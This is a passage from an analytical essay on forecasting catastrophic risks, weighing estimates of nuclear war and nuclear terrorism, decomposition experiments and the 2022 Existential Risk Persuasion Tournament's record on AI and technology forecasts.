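But Mastny also found that every Warsaw Pact scenario presumed that NATO would start the war. A government that expects an attack may believe a false report of one. Of the 14 scenarios in the model by Baum and colleagues, six begin with a state that intends to start a nuclear war, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the model. The other eight begin with a state that wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is retaliation. Evidence that neither side wanted war rules out much of the first group but counts less against the second, because neither side could be sure what the other wanted.

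Baum and colleagues summarise an earlier debate between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz held that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero, and Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation keep it higher. Mueller also thinks the risk is small, but his reason is incompatible with Waltz's, because he denies that nuclear weapons were needed to keep the peace.

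### How close were the near misses?

Nina Tannenwald, who replied to Mueller in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, argued that near misses demonstrate the risk even though nuclear war never happened, and that relying on that record amounts to playing Russian roulette.

In 1960 American early-warning systems mistook the rising moon for a Soviet launch of long-range missiles, which they reported with "99.9% certainty". Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* also describes a 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons broke up in flight. A declassified report found that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. An accidental explosion would not itself be a war, but a government might mistake it for an attack.

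During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues report that in other accounts Arkhipov merely calmed Savitsky down and the submarine never came close to firing. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Relations were already very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

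Historians disagree about how dangerous these incidents were. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many had come quite close to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Participants in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis disagreed too. Hellman (2022) reports in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. C. Douglas Dillon, who sat on the crisis committee with them, thought there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman warns that some of them may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger. The Americans did not know at the time about the submarines' torpedoes, or about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons already in Cuba.

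The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about who was right. It was 99% likely on Bundy's estimate and 67% likely on the lower of Kennedy's two, so it favours Bundy by only about 1.5 to 1.

The incidents are more informative taken together. Baum and colleagues list 60, including the Second World War itself. If each of the other 59 had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them was 0.2%. That chance rises to 5% if the risk per incident was 5%, and to 55% if it was 1%. The typical incident therefore probably did not come very close to nuclear war, even if one or two did. An average risk of 1% per incident would still give about 0.8% a year over the period the list covers, much the same as the survival record allows. These calculations treat the incidents as independent, although several came from the same few years of high tension.

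The false alarms suggest that people helped prevent nuclear war. The moonrise alarm, a 1979 alarm that led to a 3 a.m. call to the president's national security adviser, the 1983 alarm and a 1995 scare over a Norwegian research rocket all ended when someone doubted the warning or waited. If officers and leaders had a 50% chance of reacting this way each time, the chance of four such endings in a row would be 6%. If they had a 90% chance each time, it would be 66%. So Petrov's judgement may have been less exceptional than it looks, though four cases are too few to tell whether the chance of a bad reaction was one in ten or one in a thousand.

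After Three Mile Island, engineers used near misses to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. This was much easier than estimating the risk of nuclear war, because they could look up how often a valve sticks or a pump fails. Nobody can rerun the Soviet false alarm of 1983 with a hundred different officers on duty to see how many would have reported an attack.

### Did the warnings change what people did?

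A third explanation is that the danger was real and people reduced it. Mueller concedes part of this, writing that disasters were possible and that a healthy appreciation of the danger eventually led to better practices in strategy and safety. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban with Britain and set up a direct communications link, known as the hotline. The United States also began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons. Common Dreams' *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to disarmament, credits mass protest movements with an important effect on nuclear policy.

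A risk that fell over time fits the record as well as a constant risk does. Suppose the yearly risk was 3% from 1949 to 1963 and then fell to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war until 2026 would be 48%, almost the same as with a constant yearly risk of 1%. A forecaster who warned in 1960 of a 3% yearly risk would then have been right, but we could not tell that from the absence of nuclear war.

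Forecasters can't automatically take credit for the peace that followed their warnings, though. If any peace after a warning counted as proof that the warning worked, no outcome could count against it. Snow has a stronger claim than most, because he named a first step before anyone took it. But that step came soon after the crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments, and Kennedy knew how dangerous it had been without Snow's warning. To credit the warnings, a historian would need to find officials who changed a policy because of them. The Goldsboro report is closer to that kind of evidence, because it identified a specific fault and concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for the flights that carried it.

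Another test is whether dangerous incidents became rarer after the hotline was set up in 1963. Hellman lists eleven Cold War incidents besides the missile crisis. Counting the crisis, three happened in the 14 years before the hotline and nine in the next 28 years, so they did not become rarer. However, Hellman and every international relations expert he spoke to rated the others as less dangerous than the missile crisis. Continuing but milder incidents are roughly what one would expect if governments had learned to handle crises but not to avoid them. The list is a weak test because it depends on which incidents have become public and which ones Hellman thought worth including.

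Archives can also help separate the explanations. If the risk was overstated, documents should show leaders who had no plan to attack and were slow to believe a warning. If luck prevented war, they should show a single person or a faulty part stopping an escalation that everything else was pushing forward. War games are a rough substitute for crises, which nobody can repeat. An American game in 1983 escalated out of control, as did games in 2004 and 2018, and the 2018 game ended in global nuclear war. Those results suggest that escalation is likely once nuclear powers start fighting, though players in a game are not risking their own cities.

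If safety measures lowered the risk of nuclear war, the risk should rise when governments abandon them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Common Dreams reports that all nine nuclear powers are upgrading and expanding their arsenals. If the yearly risk rises as a result, it could take decades to show in the record of wars, so any earlier evidence would have to come from near misses.

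### Estimates of the risk today

Hellman, a Stanford professor, puts the risk of a major nuclear war in the decades before Russia invaded Ukraine at around 1% a year, meaning between a third of a percent and 3%. He reached this estimate by ruling out rates ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10% a year, we would expect six such wars in sixty years, with a one in 400 chance of having none. At 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years under present policies. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happens about once every sixty years, there would be ten to twenty of them in that time, and he thinks it imprudent to expect to survive that many. William Perry, a former US defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, told him he agreed with the 1% figure.

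The upper limit follows from the record, but the lower one depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. Hellman says only that the chance of full-scale war in one is above 10%. One crisis every sixty years with a 10% chance of war adds 0.17% a year. To reach 1% a year from these crises alone, each would need a 60% chance of ending in war, which is above even Kennedy's higher figure. Otherwise, the rest of the 1% would have to come from lesser incidents or more frequent major crises. Hellman's argument therefore supports an annual risk of a few tenths of a percent better than it supports 1%.

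He compares the 1% figure to playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver about once every fifteen years. At 1% a year, the risk over fifteen years is 14%, slightly less than one in six. For the war in Ukraine he raised the rate to one pull of the trigger a year, or about 17%, for as long as the war continued. The chance of escaping nuclear war for four years would be 48% at that rate, against 96% at 1% a year. Four years of war without a nuclear attack would therefore favour the lower rate by only two to one.

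Baum and colleagues declined to estimate the probability of nuclear war. They wrote that estimating the probabilities of their 14 scenarios would take considerable guesswork and would probably go badly wrong, and that experts disagree about how close the 60 incidents came to war. Their many-route model sorts the routes to war and shows which have come up before, but a forecaster who wants a total probability still has to judge how likely each route was to end in war.

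Recent assessments also tend to avoid a yearly figure for the overall risk. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts compared 17 threats to human health up to 2100 by the years of healthy life each could take away. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest. Even an unlikely threat can rank high on that measure if it would be enormously destructive.

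In the talk *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Harvard nuclear policy specialist Bunn (2026) reports that in 2022 US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukrainian forces did not reach Crimea, so Russia's restraint is little evidence against the estimate. Bunn also points to 2025, when India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale exchange of air combat, missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states.

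Bunn describes the path to nuclear war as a series of steps, from peace to crisis to conflict to nuclear use, and looks for ways to make each step less likely. He considers preventing crises key, since any military crisis between nuclear powers is dangerous. He also warns that even a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up over the long term. Over a century, it comes to nearly 10%. If no nuclear war occurs, the evidence will not favour that figure over Hellman's 1% a year by ten to one until about 2203.

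## What happened when both methods were applied to nuclear terrorism?

Forecasts of nuclear terrorism are easier to score than Cold War forecasts of nuclear war, because most had a deadline and several gave a percentage. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars feared that the group would get a nuclear bomb. Some thought a nuclear attack within ten years was more likely than not. Mueller listed the steps terrorists would have to complete, multiplied their probabilities, and got odds of one in a million or worse. The Harvard specialist Matthew Bunn also multiplied the probabilities of steps, but got 29% over ten years. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon since.

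### The high forecasts

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Graham Allison of Harvard wrote that, "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was "more likely than not". According to Mueller, Allison had warned in 1995 that without determined action there was every reason to expect such attacks before that decade ended. In 2006 he repeated the 2004 judgement, again giving it ten years, which moved the deadline from 2014 to 2016.

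The physicist Richard Garwin gave a higher estimate in 2007 testimony reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons. He put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he allowed that it could be 10%. The blogger pointed out that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years, and would have put the yearly risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure.

In late 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by Bob Graham and Jim Talent made a broader forecast. It said that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission had worked for six months and interviewed more than 250 people. Allison was one of its nine members and had also answered the survey of experts described next, so these forecasts are not independent.

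### How the Lugar survey reached 70 percent

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates for four kinds of attack, including a radiological attack with a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material.

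| Attack | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |
| At least one, if independent | 48% | 67% | 80% |

The last row combines the four figures above it and was not part of the survey. Lugar warned that the four risks were not statistically independent, so nobody could combine the medians or averages by formula. He then put the combined risk at "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten, without explaining how he got those figures. Both are close to what the medians give if the risks are independent, so he probably used that calculation, or something near it, despite his warning.

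Without independence, the ten-year medians allow the chance of at least one attack to be anywhere from 40%, if the other attacks happen only when a radiological one does, to 95%, if no two can happen together. A common cause, such as a single group able and willing to kill on a large scale, would push the chance below the 67% that independence gives. Lugar's "as much as" allows for a lower figure, but some readers missed this. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists later uses of the survey, including a news post with a headline giving a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act.

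Lugar's 29% average is for a nuclear attack by anyone, including governments. Although 79% of the experts thought terrorists were the more likely culprits, multiplying the two figures would not give the risk of nuclear terrorism, because 79% is a share of the experts, not of the risk. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question put the probability at 100%, and without them the average would have been about 25%.

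Baxter and colleagues reprint a Wall Street Journal passage in which Carl Bialik objected that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. He may have been right, but a sceptic who is selling a book has an incentive to understate the risk.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller considered the route he thought most plausible, in which terrorists obtain highly enriched uranium and build a simple bomb themselves. He listed twenty barriers the plotters must overcome, including finding a poorly guarded store, bribing insiders who then stay loyal, getting the uranium out of the country, setting up a machine shop without arousing suspicion, building a device they can't test, smuggling it into the target country and setting it off.

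If terrorists have a 50% chance of passing each of twenty barriers, which Mueller thought absurdly generous, their chance of passing all of them is 1 in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, it falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion.

Those figures depend on how finely Mueller divided the plot. He noted that he could have split his fifth barrier, a successful handover of genuine uranium, into three. At 50% each, that would have lowered the estimated chance of success to about one in four million without making the plot any harder. Yudkowsky criticised Silver's stages for the same weakness. Mueller also cites two analysts who used fewer barriers. Michael Levi got about 11% from ten barriers at 80% each, and Brian Jenkins got 12.5% from three at 50%.

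Mueller's defence is that a 50% chance of success was far too high for many of the barriers, especially keeping bribed insiders loyal and assembling a skilled team that never wavers. He contrasted the task with the 2001 hijackings, which needed nineteen men, basic flying lessons and no help from criminals.

He tried to make the barriers independent of one another, but conceded that some might be linked. Even if the links made success a thousand times more likely, he argued, the odds would rise only from 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 3.5 million. But the same thousandfold increase would raise the result of his 50% calculation to about 1 in 1,000.

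Several barriers on the list are linked because they assume that the authorities know the uranium is missing. The plotters have to escape pursuit, avoid police on high alert and trust smugglers who could collect a reward. If nobody notices the theft, all of these become easier at once. The group's skill also affects many barriers together. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred comes from a group with an 87% chance of passing each barrier, and that the other ninety-nine come from groups with a 50% chance. The average chance at each barrier is only just above 50%, but the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 1 in 1,600.

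Lowering the weaker groups' chances to one in three barely changes that result, because nearly all the risk comes from the capable group. The result is still about two million times Mueller's 1 in 3.5 billion, so his thousandfold allowance would be far too small. Nobody knows whether one attempt in a hundred is a fair guess, but the overall risk depends much more on whether a capable group exists than on how badly a typical group would do.

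### Why Bunn's steps gave 29 percent

Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) combined stepwise and many-route reasoning and allowed for repeated attempts. Bunn assumed that two groups were willing and able to attempt nuclear terrorism, and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. A group could try to get a weapon or its material in four ways.

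| Way of getting a weapon or material | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A state provides it | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of success. The group then has a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

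0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056

Two groups with a 30% chance each make 0.6 attempts a year, or six in ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 0.29

One line of Bunn's published calculation uses 0.5 for the chance of getting help from a state, but his result is consistent with the 5% in his list of inputs. That result equals the average in Lugar's survey, which Bunn attributes to coincidence. He offered his inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own.

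Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Grouping Mueller's barriers by Bunn's three steps shows where the gap comes from. The match is rough because Bunn's first step includes ways of getting a weapon that Mueller left out.

| Step | Mueller's barriers | Mueller, at 50% each | Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 1–5 | 3% | 20% |
| Making a working bomb | 6–15 | 0.1% | 40% |
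| Delivering and detonating it | 16–20 | 3% | 70% |

The largest gap, a factor of about 400, is in making the bomb. Mueller quotes two Swiss physicists who thought a group without state backing could hardly build one, while Bunn cites a 1977 study for Congress that said a small group with a modest machine shop and no secret documents might manage it. But by Mueller's count, only one or two of these ten barriers are technical. Most of the others concern transport, recruitment, loyalty and secrecy, and a group with a safe hiding place might pass several of those together.

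The number of attempts explains almost none of the gap. Bunn expected six in a decade, and Mueller could imagine a dozen or so in all. A dozen attempts at one in a million each would still add up to only about 1 in 87,000. Bunn's extra routes don't explain much either. Insider theft, the closest match to Mueller's scenario, accounts for 9 of the 20 points in Bunn's first step, so dropping the other three routes would cut his risk per attempt by only about half. To get Bunn's 5.6% per attempt from twenty equal barriers, a group would need about an 87% chance at each.

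The number of attempts matters in Bunn's model. He knew of three to six in the previous fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year, but used 0.6 in case some had gone undetected. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be between 11% and 21% instead of 29%. Bunn calculated that halving both the chance of making a bomb and the chance that each way of getting the material works would reduce the risk from 29% to 8%.

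These inputs also affect one another. Bunn expected groups to try more often when they thought they could succeed. If Mueller is right about the barriers, a group that understood them would rarely try, which would lower the risk further.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorist attack on America, more likely than not | 2014 | None |
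| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere, 29% on average | 2015 | None |
| Lugar, 2005 | Any of the four attacks, up to 70% | 2015 | None, unless a chemical attack counts |
| Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorist attack anywhere, 29% | 2016 | None |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion, 20% | 2008 | None |
| Graham–Talent commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction, more likely than not | End of 2013 | Depends on the definition |

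The nuclear forecasts are easy to score, but the broader ones are harder because "weapon of mass destruction" covers everything from a bomb that could destroy a city to a canister of gas. Mueller observed that insurgents in Iraq had added chlorine to some of their bombs with little effect, and that a similar incident before the end of 2013 would, strictly speaking, make the commission's forecast correct. American law defines the term even more broadly. A court convicted a man in Rockford, Illinois, of attempting to use weapons of mass destruction after he bought fake hand grenades from an informant.

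Lugar's question on chemical weapons was narrower, since it asked about a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities". The chlorine bombings in Iraq took place within his ten-year period, but a reader who agrees with Mueller that they were ineffectual would not count them. The deadliest chemical attack of the period killed hundreds of people with sarin at Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The United States blamed the Syrian government, which blamed the rebels. If the government was responsible, the attack doesn't fit the usual meaning of terrorism, although it killed far more people than the incidents that might fit the commission's wording.

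Allison and the commission could also say that the world changed course. Governments improved security at nuclear sites, and Mueller agreed that Russia's materials were much safer by 2009 than 10 or 15 years earlier. In one of Bunn's examples, better security cuts the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. But Mueller questions whether anyone could say exactly what the "current path" was.

The experts' median estimates gave each of the four kinds of attack a 75% to 90% chance of not happening within five years. Even if the four were independent, there was a 52% chance that none would happen, so some readers judged the survey too harshly. Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked in December that the worst had not happened so far, and that 2010 would apparently have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

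### What the quiet years can distinguish

The table gives the chance of no nuclear terrorism over ten and twenty years at several constant yearly risks. Most of the forecasts covered ten years, and about twenty years separate Bunn's article from 2026.

| Yearly risk | Ten years without an attack | Twenty years without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Garwin) | 11% | 1% |
| 6.7% (the least that makes an attack within ten years as likely as not) | 50% | 25% |
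| 3.4% (Bunn) | 71% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% |
| One in a billion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack are strong evidence against a risk of 20% a year, although Garwin gave that figure only for the next year and other people extended it. Such a record is about 43 times as probable at Bunn's 3.4% a year. Bunn's figure gives about a 50% chance of no attack in twenty years, so the record favours a risk of one in a billion a year over his by only two to one. It favours one in a billion over 1% a year by just 1.2 to 1, and that ratio would reach ten to one only after about 230 years without an attack.

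Mueller was right in 2018 that nuclear terrorism had never happened, but its absence can't support his estimate of one in a million over an estimate of 1%.

Earlier steps are a better test because they should happen more often than an explosion. At Bunn's rates, we would expect twelve attempts in twenty years, each with a 20% chance of getting a weapon or enough material for one. The chance that all twelve fail at that step is 7%, compared with a 50% chance of no nuclear attack over the same period. No group is publicly known to have succeeded, although one could have done so in secret.

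The older record looks similar. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda apparently bought a cylinder of supposed uranium in about 1993, but it proved to be fake. Mueller reported that all known thefts of highly enriched uranium totaled less than 16 pounds, when a crude bomb needs more than 100. So Bunn's figures for the number of attempts, or for their chance of getting the material, were probably too high. This evidence is of little help in judging whether a group that had the uranium could build a bomb, which is where Bunn and Mueller differ most.

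Estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in the coming decade ranged from 1% to 50% when Bunn wrote, and Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, also finds wide differences. Even a 1% risk would justify a good deal of spending, because Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, which makes the expected loss $40 billion over ten years. With six attempts, each at Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss is about $23 million. It would take centuries without an attack to show which figure is closer. Inspectors can find out much sooner whether a research reactor still protects its bomb-grade uranium with only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, as Bunn said some did in 2006.

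## Are the well-known cases a fair sample?

The best-known tests of stepwise and many-route forecasts are mostly failures, partly because failing made them well known. People quote a stepwise estimate when an event estimated to be unlikely happens, as with Trump's nomination, and they quote a warning of catastrophe when the catastrophe doesn't happen. Mueller collected many of the famous Cold War forecasts for a list of failed predictions. Hardly anyone quotes the critics of American defence policy who, by Wohlstetter's account, rightly thought nuclear war extremely unlikely.

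A list made this way can consist entirely of failures even if the methods behind it are sound. Suppose forecasters make 500 stepwise estimates of 2% and 50 many-route warnings at 80%, and both methods are perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast | Number made | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise estimate of 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Many-route warning at 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

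If people remember only the 10 surprises in the first row and the 10 false alarms in the second, their list will contain 20 failures and no successes.

Suppose a worse stepwise method also gives 2% each time, but its events happen 10% of the time. Three forecasts picked at random are 125 times as likely to have all failed under the worse method. But someone who searches 500 forecasts for three striking failures will almost certainly find them with either method, so finding them is almost no evidence about which method was used.

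Selection matters less for some cases than for others. Standard and Poor's downgraded 27% of all the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, a percentage based on the successes as well as the failures. A critic could still have chosen mortgage securities because they did worse than other things the agencies rated. A bad calculation is also wrong however the case was chosen. Averaging a realistic failure rate for control rods with an absurd one was a mistake whether or not a reactor later melted down. The famous cases are therefore good evidence of how these methods go wrong but poor evidence of how often they do.

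No list of past forecasts can include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The failed forecasts of extinction are also not independent evidence. If ten people predicted extinction by 2000, the single fact that humanity survived made all ten wrong.

### Warnings that came true

Some warnings that named several routes to catastrophe did come true. The calculations in Rasmussen's study ranked the kinds of fault that combined at Three Mile Island among the important risks, although people remember the study for the low core-melt figure that the same calculations produced. Nobody can score that ranking strictly because it had no deadline.

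The Shuttle engineers estimated a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, which implied 1.35 losses over the whole programme. NASA lost two Shuttles, one in 1986 to a leaking booster joint and one in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged a wing. An estimate of the chance of loss from any cause covers both accidents, even if its author had thought of only one. Writers usually tell the story to illustrate the managers' mistake, though the engineers' figure was about right.

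Covid-19 is a less clear case. Epidemiologists had warned for years that a new respiratory virus could spread around the world, but pandemics recur, so an undated warning will eventually come true. Influenza had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years or so, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At that rate, the chance of another within any ten years is about a third. Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so a forecaster who listed only influenza as a route would have missed it.

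### Experiments on splitting a question

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers choose the questions before they see the answers. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and asked them to estimate ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied together. The table gives the typical factor by which each group missed the true value, so 1 would be a perfect answer.

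| Quantity | Direct guess | Multiplied parts |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Yearly immigrants from Argentina to the US | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
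| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with six quantities and hurt with four. Only five of the differences are too large to attribute to chance, and four of those favour splitting. Most of the gains came from the last six quantities, which are all in the millions or billions. For these, MacGregor and Armstrong describe roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got that number by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one by the other instead gives a typical improvement of about three- or fourfold, which is still large.

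The experimenters had expected this pattern because people have little feel for very large numbers and tend to guess too low. They expected people to guess too high for very small numbers, such as one in ten million. If that is right, a stepwise estimate of a rare disaster may be lower than a direct guess because it is more accurate. But the experiment included no small numbers and no probabilities of events.

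MacGregor and Armstrong also give two conditions for splitting to work. The parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in the parts should not all lean the same way, because they would then compound. The estimate of Argentine immigration met neither condition. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were correlated. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. It recommends splitting the same problem in more than one way and reconciling the results.

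Reactor accidents met the first condition fairly well, because engineers had records of valves and pumps but no record of meltdowns. Silver's nomination stages did not meet it, because he knew little more about Trump's chances of winning delegates than about Trump's chances of winning the nomination.

The experiment also could not have detected the bias that Yudkowsky described, in which extra stages push an estimate towards zero, because the factors multiplied to estimate wheat production can be greater than one, unlike probabilities.

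### What skilled forecasters do

Some skilled forecasters do split questions into stages. The remark under Yudkowsky's post that top forecasters used stages all the time came from someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments and identified the most accurate participants as "superforecasters". This person did not recall anyone thinking the method inaccurate. That is one unnamed person's memory, and good forecasters might have done as well without stages. Still, the tournaments scored people on their results, so a method that regularly led to probabilities that were far too low should have lowered its users' scores.

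In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a related technique. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

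"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected the answers to move their estimates. The study recorded how much they expected to change their minds, but it did not test whether the trees made anyone more accurate. The sample was also small, with eight people giving quick answers about remote events. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they had expected. If the forecasters change their minds much more than they predicted, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that people who only imagine a surprise adjust too little.

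### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, to forecast 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had been settled by the time of its 2025 check. The organisers wrote these questions before anyone knew the answers, which makes them a fairer sample than a list of famous mistakes.

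The forecasters badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

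If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If the outcomes were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the ratio would be under four to one. The true ratio is probably somewhere between these two.

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad is close to the 2% that Silver gave Trump, but they do not seem to have reached it by multiplying steps. The institute presents the olympiad answers as forecasts of the year in which an AI would win gold. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that forecasters gave an early, a middle and a late date on a similar question about when advanced AI would arrive. The 2.3% therefore probably came from each forecaster's spread of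 dates, which is a direct judgement about the whole event.

Stepwise reasoning did appear in the discussion of advanced AI. That question required one system to meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test and learning an old video game, and some forecasters thought meeting all four would be much harder than meeting any one. Another team pointed out that Gato, a single system built by the AI company DeepMind, could already do diverse tasks, which is an argument that the four abilities share a common cause.

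Splitting a question into steps does not always lower the answer. Hadshar describes researchers putting superforecasters' answers into a model that estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative" AI. The model gave about 35% by 2070. When asked directly for the chance of transformative AI by then, superforecasters said 3.8%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the direct question defined transformative AI by a year of more than 15% world economic growth, having the computing power is not the same as having the AI, and the researchers left the model's other assumptions unchanged. But the model's figure is about nine times higher, and a critic of stepwise estimates would expect it to be lower.

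The direct answers also had problems. Superforecasters gave a median of 3% for such a year of growth by 2100, less than the 3.8% they gave for 2070. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some of them contradicted themselves.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected. Individual forecasters also did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The low forecasts for those events were right, but people rarely remember them.

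### What a proper test would need

A proper test would compare methods on the same questions, as the Oregon experiment did with quantities. Researchers would write the questions in advance, randomly assign forecasters to judge each event directly, by steps or by routes, and publish every result. The test would need many questions because the events are rare. If a method gives 2% to events that happen 5% of the time, it takes about 180 independent questions on average before the results favour 5% over 2% by twenty to one. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and many of them shared causes.

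Researchers could run part of the test without waiting to see whether the forecast events happen. They could ask one group to estimate the chance of an event in three steps and another to estimate the chance of the same event in twelve. The number of steps doesn't change the actual chance, so if the twelve-step estimates are consistently lower, the difference measures the bias from adding steps. They could test routes the same way, by asking one group about "war by accident" and another about six kinds of accident.

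Even a good test on ordinary questions might not apply to catastrophes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) points out that feedback on such forecasts is slow, and that it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. The 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their views on long-term risks, so those results do not show whose view of extinction to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, specialists were still more pessimistic than superforecasters, and neither group had changed the other's views much.

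Tetlock's proposed substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The tournament used it for its long-run questions. This method encourages forecasters to understand one another's arguments, but if most of the group makes the same mistake, those who predict that mistake will get the best scores.

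## Do the stepwise failures discredit low estimates of AI risk?

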